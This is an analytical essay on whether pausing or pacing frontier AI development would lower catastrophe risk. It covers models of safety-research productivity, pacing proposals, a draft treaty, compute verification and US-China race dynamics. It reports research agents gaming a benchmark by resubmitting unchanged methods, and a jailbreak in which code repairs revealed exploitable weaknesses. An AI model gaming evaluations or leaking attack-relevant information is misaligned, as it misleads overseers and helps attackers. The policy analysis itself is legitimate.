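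Some of the mistakes would also be unlike human ones. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. And a hundred AI-written studies could be worth little more than one if copies of one model, with the same blind spot, wrote them all. Researchers might not discover the error until after the launch.

Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method for another chance at a higher score. The team could detect this because it had written clear rules and kept the tests out of the agents' reach, but no such rules exist for judging whether evidence shows that a model is safe.

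AI also seems worse at choosing what research to try than at carrying it out. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals from six models, based on literature up to 2025, with work people published in 2026. In blinded reviews, experts rated the AI proposals furthest behind the published work on expected chance of success. AI ideas that matched no human paper did worst.

That seems to conflict with another of Chen and colleagues' results, in which agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea. But an agent that can test 150 methods in two days doesn't need to be good at picking one. Judgement matters more when each experiment takes weeks. A pause would probably help that slow research most, since agents can finish the quick kind in days with or without one.

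### How much a year could buy

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models what a pause would achieve at different rates of safety progress. The model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms the best experts at nearly everything. Gan uses the judgement of the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, that at full speed this period would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of permanent loss of control.

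In the scenario, a year of safety research at the usual level of effort reduces the danger from later models by 64%, far more than the 10% a year in most of the earlier examples. If a company paused for a year at the start and moved its capability researchers' compute to safety, the risk would fall from 75% to 15%. But if the same work gave a tenth as much protection, the risk would still be about 68%. If it gave none, and development resumed at its old pace, the risk would rise slightly, to 75.7%, because the existing model could go wrong during the pause.

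Nobody has measured which of these is closest to the truth, and Gan treats the productivity of safety research as the central unknown. Anyone who says that a one-year pause would make AI safe, or that it would achieve nothing, is therefore guessing how productive that research would be.

Gan also considers when to pause. If safety research stays equally productive throughout the period, the best time is the start. If it instead becomes three times as productive as models improve, and half of what researchers learn at the start is obsolete by the end, the best time is about nine months in. However, waiting until then lowers the final risk only from 30% to 27%. A pause in the last two months or so does harm, because the model in use is already dangerous and little development remains for new knowledge to make safer. This is a reason to doubt plans that save the whole pause for the last moment,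 though the result depends on the 18-month schedule and is weak evidence about a pause years earlier.

### Amodei's two plans

Amodei's September essay sets out three steps. The first, which Anthropic has committed to, is giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, as banks sometimes do with supervisors. The second is an agreement among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, which would need their governments' help. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments.

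On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
3. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding.
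5. Pacing would keep the growth of capabilities in step with safety.

He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build AI first, expects great benefits from it, and thinks people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The speed limit is the most specific of the five. For 60 to 90 days after training a significantly better model, a company could not use it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own and also delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

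These waits would delay AI by less than their full length, because research continues with the previous model. If each new model makes research twice as fast, then in an 80-day wait researchers do work that would take 40 days with the new model, so the wait sets them back 40 days.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of the total delay, assuming that the rule started in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model. Lifland calls that assumption generous. The estimates are medians with wide ranges.

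| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland expects the six-week delay in pretraining to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, because other research at the company would continue.

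If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months removes 3 or 4% of it, so a *P* of 20% would fall to just over 19%. At the rate in Gan's scenario, the same delay removes between a quarter and a third of the remaining risk. The value of the waiting period depends far more on *k* than on whether it lasts 60 days or 90.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day promise "lame". He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei proposes slowing to 85. He calculates that if AI passes beyond human control after six more generations of Claude, six waits of 14 days would gain at most 84 days. Even that is probably too high, because it assumes progress stops during each wait. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the gain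 would be 42 days.

Häggström is right that a 14-day wait would lower the risk very little. Lifland thinks the experiment is still useful practice for longer waits, which seems fair, since nobody has tried such a rule. But Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the 60-day wait unless its rivals do. The strength of that objection depends on what a company can achieve by slowing down alone.

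A deeper disagreement is about how much time is needed. Amodei writes that, with the right choices, people can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that he gives no argument for this. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown. To bring *P* from 30% to 1% in two years, safety work would have to remove 82% of the remaining risk each year. The same reduction would take a little over three years at the rate in Gan's scenario and 32 years at 10% a year. Results from automated researchers make the faster rates more believable for known faults, but no evidence yet supports them for *P* as a whole.

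### What customers and patients would lose

Gan estimates what customers would lose if a regulator capped the monthly risk of catastrophe and allowed no more than a year's delay. In the most cautious version, the company spends a year on safety research alone, then repeats its original development schedule with all its spare compute going to safety. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as the scenario assumes, customers would lose 4.1% of the value over five years, but about half over the first two.

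These figures leave out people who die before a cure arrives. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If superintelligence would prevent half of the world's 62 million deaths a year, a four-month delay would result in around ten million more deaths. To save as many existing people in expectation, the delay would have to lower *P* by about 0.13 percentage points. If *P* starts at 10%, safety work could do that by removing about 4% of the remaining risk each year.

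### Chips and ideas that pile up

Patel's main worry about a global pause is that companies would keep building data centres during it. They would have good reason to, because most proposals let them keep selling access to existing models. The compute used in training has historically doubled about every six months, so if that growth continued, companies would end a two-year halt with 16 times as much. Under the square-root rule, research would then go four times as fast, even with no increase in labour.

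Ideas would accumulate too, since researchers could keep inventing methods and testing them on small models during a halt. OpenAI's pretraining loss may have fallen suddenly because the company applied two years of research at once. If so, the end of a halt could bring a similar but larger drop.

Faster progress after a halt is not necessarily more dangerous. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start lowers the risk by nearly five percentage points if compute keeps growing, even if researchers learn nothing during the pause. The company has more chips when it resumes, so it spends less time with each of the dangerous models that follow. This assumes that the danger of training stronger models depends on how far capabilities advance and not on how fast. Many people who want a halt believe that speed does matter, because faster progress might not leave enough time to notice and fix faults.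 If they are right, the growth in compute during the halt could cancel some or all of the halt's benefit.

Spare chips could also make the restart safer. After a one-year pause, a company in Gan's scenario could follow its original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the freed compute for safety research. But it would have to choose not to use that compute to go faster, so anyone who proposes a halt should say who would set the pace afterwards.

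### Less careful developers

A halt that binds only some developers gives the others time to catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country's closest rival is four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. That lead would shrink even during a pause that both sides respected. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates that after two years of such a pause, the follower would need less than six months to catch up, because compute would have kept growing.

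Suppose the leader's launch would have a *P* of 10% and a less careful rival's would have a *P* of 20%. If a year's pause lowers the leader's *P* to 9%, it increases the overall risk if it creates more than a 9% chance that the rival launches first. If the pause lowers the leader's *P* to 3.6%, as it would at the rate in Gan's scenario, it increases the overall risk only if that chance is above 39%. The argument that a rival would take over is therefore strong against a pause that achieves little, but becomes much weaker as the pause achieves more.

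### Lost investment and a pause that never ends

Some people fear that development would never restart after a pause. The blog post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on cheaper computing and growing investment. In wolajacy's view, investment depends on momentum, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long period with little funding. wolajacy thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction, and that there may never be a better chance than now.

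Investors may well be that easily frightened, but the argument also implies that computing will keep getting cheaper. If its price halves every two and a half years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $600 million in ten years, which many companies and governments could pay. Lost investment could therefore delay superintelligence for years, but it seems unlikely to prevent it forever. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced a small slowdown, the 14-day wait, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors might react very differently to a real halt.

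Katja Grace, who led the large survey of AI researchers, thinks an extremely long stop is unlikely. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that people probably won't forget about superintelligence if it is as valuable as its supporters say. She compares people who fear such a stop to someone on fire who doesn't want anyone to put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. She also thinks that too much regulation would do far less harm than too little.

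Her first point is convincing about forgetting, but a halt could also last because an agency had the power to extend it and nobody had the power to end it. If never building superintelligence would be as bad as a catastrophe, which is roughly wolajacy's view, a pause that lowered *P* from 20% to 15% would be worthwhile only if the chance of its becoming permanent was below about 6%. Someone who thinks humanity could have a good future without superintelligence can accept a much higher chance. The two writers disagree about values as well as the odds.

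### How to tell whether delay is working

The most useful check would be whether safety researchers get better at predicting the next model's faults. Before each new model, they could write down which faults they expect and how well they expect their fixes to carry over, then compare the predictions with what happens. Chen and colleagues suggest training an AI to make such forecasts from the records of earlier models. If the predictions improved from one generation to the next, that would be direct evidence that extra time makes stronger models safer. A complete halt would eventually end this test, because there would be no next generation. Pacing would allow the test to continue, and a halt could keep some of that advantage by letting a few secure laboratories train models only for testing.

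Researchers could also check whether their fixes last. Chen and colleagues did not test whether a repaired model keeps its good behaviour after a lot of reinforcement learning on other tasks. If the faults kept coming back, *k* would be lower than the benchmarks suggest. It would also be a bad sign if scores on known faults improved every month while unfamiliar kinds of incident stayed as frequent.

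Deliberately planting errors in AI-written safety research could test the people who review it, and the same method could test officials who supervise automated decisions. If the reviewers missed most of the planted errors, a growing number of reassuring studies would be poor evidence that *P* was falling.

An inspector could get an answer sooner, within weeks, by checking how companies use their compute. In Gan's scenario, a company normally devotes half of its compute to capability research and 5% to safety. During a pause, safety research goes about twice as fast as usual if it gets the freed compute, but only half as fast as usual if all the compute goes to serving customers. It would also help to measure, every few months, how capable a model people can train with a fixed amount of compute. If that capability rose quickly while knowledge about safety did not, the halt would mostly lead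 to faster capability progress once it ended.

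## Whether a halt could be agreed and enforced

A halt lowers the risk only while it holds. Most plans for enforcing one start with chips, because inspectors would need something they can find and count. Ideas and software are easy to copy and hide, but a frontier training run needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that draw a lot of power. Also, few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced processors in AI chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of a machine essential to producing them.

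### How the US government stopped a model

In June 2026 the White House imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had just released. The order shut both models down, and they were still offline a week later. American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. That may be why Anthropic couldn't go on serving Americans, since it would have had to check who its users were.

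The administration's reason was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Fable refused to hack a server when asked directly, but it would repair faulty code, and its repairs revealed which weaknesses an attacker could use. Critics replied that older models on sale at the time found the same weaknesses easily. They also said Anthropic could not fix the problem without making Fable bad at programming.

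So a government can take a domestic company's model off the market within hours, using powers it already has. But this order only kept customers from using finished models, whereas a halt would have to stop the development of new ones. Rival companies carried on, and by November Anthropic was selling stronger versions of both models. The order also had weak grounds, and officials who overreact to a minor jailbreak might also miss a serious danger.

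### The draft agreement of November 2025

Stopping development everywhere would take a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, contains a full draft of one. The draft turns the prohibition that the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for into rules. The United States and China would lead the agreement through a council that acts only when both agree. A technical body would administer the agreement, and its director could tighten the limits immediately for 30 days.

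The draft measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations and chip clusters by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their computing power.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed if it uses approved methods and American and Chinese inspectors on site both give written permission |
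| Training with less than 10²² operations | Free |
| Keeping a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

The top limit is about a twentieth of the training compute GPT-4 is thought to have used and a thousandth of the limit Aguirre proposes. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Countries would have 120 days to find their large clusters, register them and bring them into monitored facilities. They would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models for customers.

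Inspectors could check what the chips are doing by using cameras, measuring power and network traffic, and rerunning some of the declared work to see whether the results match. With present methods, training a model requires chips to exchange data much faster than running one for customers does. Connecting the chips with slow cables would therefore largely limit a facility to running models for customers. If inspectors could not tell what a facility was doing, the facility would have to switch off its AI chips.

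The draft also restricts research into better general-purpose training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways to spread training across many small sites. Even teaching or publishing the prohibited part of this research would be illegal. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in high-risk organisations and protect whistleblowers.

Countries would first respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the offending project by other means. Gathering chips in known places makes them easier to disable. But the council could not act against the United States or China without the offender's agreement, so the other country would have to respond alone.

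Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence are effective. They think this could take decades.

### Where the draft is weakest

Better algorithms would erode these limits, as they would Aguirre's, so limits on chips can't hold for long unless research is limited too. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years. Sixteen H100s, which anyone could own without monitoring, would finish that in about nine days. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of seven.

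Secret sites are a smaller problem at first. Intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s or more. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could exceed the draft's top limit in 12 days, but it would need almost eight months to match GPT-4's training and 32 years to reach Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷. A small secret project could therefore easily break the rules long before it threatened anyone, provided that algorithms stopped improving.

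The research ban is harder to verify than the limits on chips, because inspectors can count chips but not ideas. Scher and colleagues answer that the research depends on few people. The top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. That was a reasonable answer in 2025, but AI now does a growing share of the research. A government that kept an existing model running could use it to look for better algorithms while its human researchers truthfully told inspectors they had stopped.

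The draft treaty largely assumes that existing models can't advance AI research much. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to, and that controlling more capable ones would require far more invasive checks on how people use them. METR's finding that AI has greatly sped up research at Anthropic suggests that such checks are already necessary. A treaty signed now would have to require monitoring of what existing models are doing as well as what companies are training, and the methods for monitoring models in use are much less developed.

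### The race as a game

Even a treaty that inspectors could enforce is useless if each country does better by refusing to sign. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to identify when refusing is the better choice. Aguirre and a co-author are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing is faster, but a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which is a catastrophe for both. Each state scores −*C* in a catastrophe. Otherwise, the winner scores 1 and the loser scores 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner takes everything, *W* is 1 and the loser scores 0.

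Suppose the winner takes everything and the states are equally capable. Each then has a 50% chance of winning if they make the same choice. With the paper's lowest setting for technological uncertainty, a state that races against a paused rival wins 82% of the time. Its expected score is

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × *C*).

The other scores follow in the same way.

| What the state and its rival do | Score if *C* = 1 | Score if *C* = 5 | Score if *C* = 10 |
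|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The state races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| The state pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

If *C* is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, even though both states would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. This is the prisoner's dilemma that critics of a moratorium have in mind. If *C* is 5, each state does best by doing the same as its rival. If *C* is 10, pausing is better even if the rival races. The best strategy changes when *C* is about 1.6 and again when it is about 8.9.

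Those numbers are easier to judge as gambles. A government choosing between a certain but safe loss of the race and a gamble on winning it would accept up to a 39% chance of catastrophe at a *C* of 1.6, but only up to 10% at 8.9. Leaders who would accept more than a 39% chance should race, and those who would refuse even a 10% chance should pause, alone if they have to.

Between the two thresholds, a state's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to race. At a *C* of 5, it should pause unless it puts that chance above 80%. At a *C* of 2, a 21% chance is enough to make racing the better choice. Good inspections therefore matter most when leaders are only moderately afraid of a catastrophe.

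A smaller prize makes a pause easier to agree on. If *W* is 0.7 instead of 1, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A large lead has mixed effects. If one state would win an equal race 88% of the time, it should pause whatever its rival does once *C* is above 1.4, but the rival should join only above 3.6. Since the United States is ahead, China would be harder to persuade under this model.

The model fits a careful slowdown better than a prohibition, because a state that pauses can still win. A mutual pause is worth 0.50 in the model because each state has an even chance of getting superintelligence safely, but under a prohibition nobody gets it. If a prohibition lowered that value to 0.25 for each state, the lower threshold would rise from 1.6 to 3.6. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, but they cite mostly American polls, open letters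 and international summits, which are weak evidence of how Chinese leaders would value *C*.

### A verified slowdown

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for a slowdown. Axios' *First look* describes it as a verified agreement between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Capabilities would keep growing until the mid-2030s, when AI would outperform top human experts, and then stop while researchers worked on alignment. If they failed, the pause could continue indefinitely.

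Under the plan Kokotajlo explained in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), each country would regulate its own companies and let the others check that it was doing so. Companies would publish almost everything about how they train models, so that outsiders could spot unsafe practices and other developers could catch up. About 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare, and the monitoring hardware would add at most about 1% to the cost of a new one.

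The plan also deals with the chips that would pile up during a slowdown. If the deal collapsed, countries would destroy the data centres built since it began, so that nobody could restart the race with ten or a hundred times the computing power. The aim is sensible, but the promise would be hard to keep, because a government that expected a race would have a strong reason to save its newest data centres.

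Plan A would require countries to give up less than the draft treaty would, since they would still get very capable AI and rapid economic growth, but it would also allow more dangerous models to exist. Kokotajlo argues that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. This argument is convincing while the open projects are advancing, but once they pause, even a slow secret project would eventually overtake them.

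The plan estimates a 5–20% chance that it or something like it will happen. Even if that happens, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. Supporters of a prohibition could fairly say that a risk that high is a reason to stop earlier.

### One company stopping alone

A single company could pause without waiting for a treaty, but Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") argues against relying on this. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander opposes the view that safety-minded companies must stop, and their employees quit, even if everyone else keeps racing. Alexander would prefer a global pause but doubts that it will happen. Without one, he wants the most careful companies to be ahead so that they can use their lead to work on safety. If they have already stopped, the leaders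 will be companies that care less about safety.

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) that this fallback amounts to accelerating, because each company can call itself the good one and race to stay ahead of the others. Alexander later replied that his first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies (quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace, 2026). The two are therefore closer than the argument suggests, and disagree mainly about what to do if both kinds of pause fail.

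Geoffrey Irving, who had already called for a pause, thinks Alexander attacks a weak version of the idea. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), he proposes that a company stop its frontier training, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too, and move the staff involved to alignment and products. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with rivals. If nobody followed, it would resume training.

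This answers much of Alexander's objection, because a company that resumes after a few months has not left the race. Irving also denies that it is always easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do, since they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which companies rarely do. His own plan has the same difficulty after the pause begins, when the company must decide whether its rivals' response is good enough to justify staying paused.

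Whether a pause is worth attempting depends on how likely others are to follow. Suppose the overall risk is 15%, and a failed pause would add one percentage point by helping less careful rivals. If a successful pause gave the whole industry a year for safety work that removed 10% of the risk, the risk would fall by 1.5 points, and the attempt would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 40%. If that work removed 64% of the risk, as in Gan's scenario, a chance of about 9% would be enough.

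Lifland wants the United States to try something similar as a country. It would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China it was serious, then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume, but go as slowly as it could without losing.

### Whether a ban needs a surveillance state

Enforcing the draft treaty in its first years would take less than the "exhaustive surveillance state" that Max Hodak says a ban would require. Inspectors would monitor data centres, and very few people own 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments already station inspectors in nuclear power plants and slaughterhouses without monitoring consumers.

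His objection is stronger against the research ban, under which officials would track thousands of people who had committed no crime and could punish them for teaching. It would also grow stronger if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues admit that if the present trend continued, ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, and they say that monitoring those computers would be morally undesirable whether or not it worked. A long prohibition could therefore force governments to choose between searching homes and abandoning the prohibition.

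In the 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose warned that enforcing a global pause would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because an obedient superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. This is a good reply if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, a halt would give governments new powers long before it prevented anything.

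### Whether a halt would hand the lead to China

Critics object that a halt would give China the lead. This is a serious objection to a long pause by the United States alone, since Scher and colleagues expect a Chinese company to catch up in about six months, but a poor one if the pause binds both countries. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* mocks opponents who keep answering proposals for a joint pause as if they were for a unilateral one. It says the real worries are that China might refuse, or agree and then cheat.

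Kokotajlo adds that Chinese companies depend heavily on American advances, so slowing the United States would slow China too. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. That would gain some time, but Chinese companies could still catch up to what American companies had already achieved.

Chinese officials have supported international rules on AI without offering to halt its development. In November 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Joe Biden that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said at Davos in January 2025 that nobody can accelerate with confidence without working brakes. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. Some Chinese scientists have gone further. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the computer scientist Andrew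 Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, joined Yoshua Bengio and others in calling for "red lines", including a ban on AI copying or improving itself without human approval.

Chinese businesses are also investing heavily. Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. American leaders also warn about AI while their companies race to build it, so neither the speeches nor the spending shows what China would accept in a negotiation.

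A small trial would be more informative. Scher and colleagues suggest building up to their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. For example, two countries could each let the other's inspectors monitor one large data centre for a few months. If either government refused even that, a treaty covering every large cluster in the world would have little chance.
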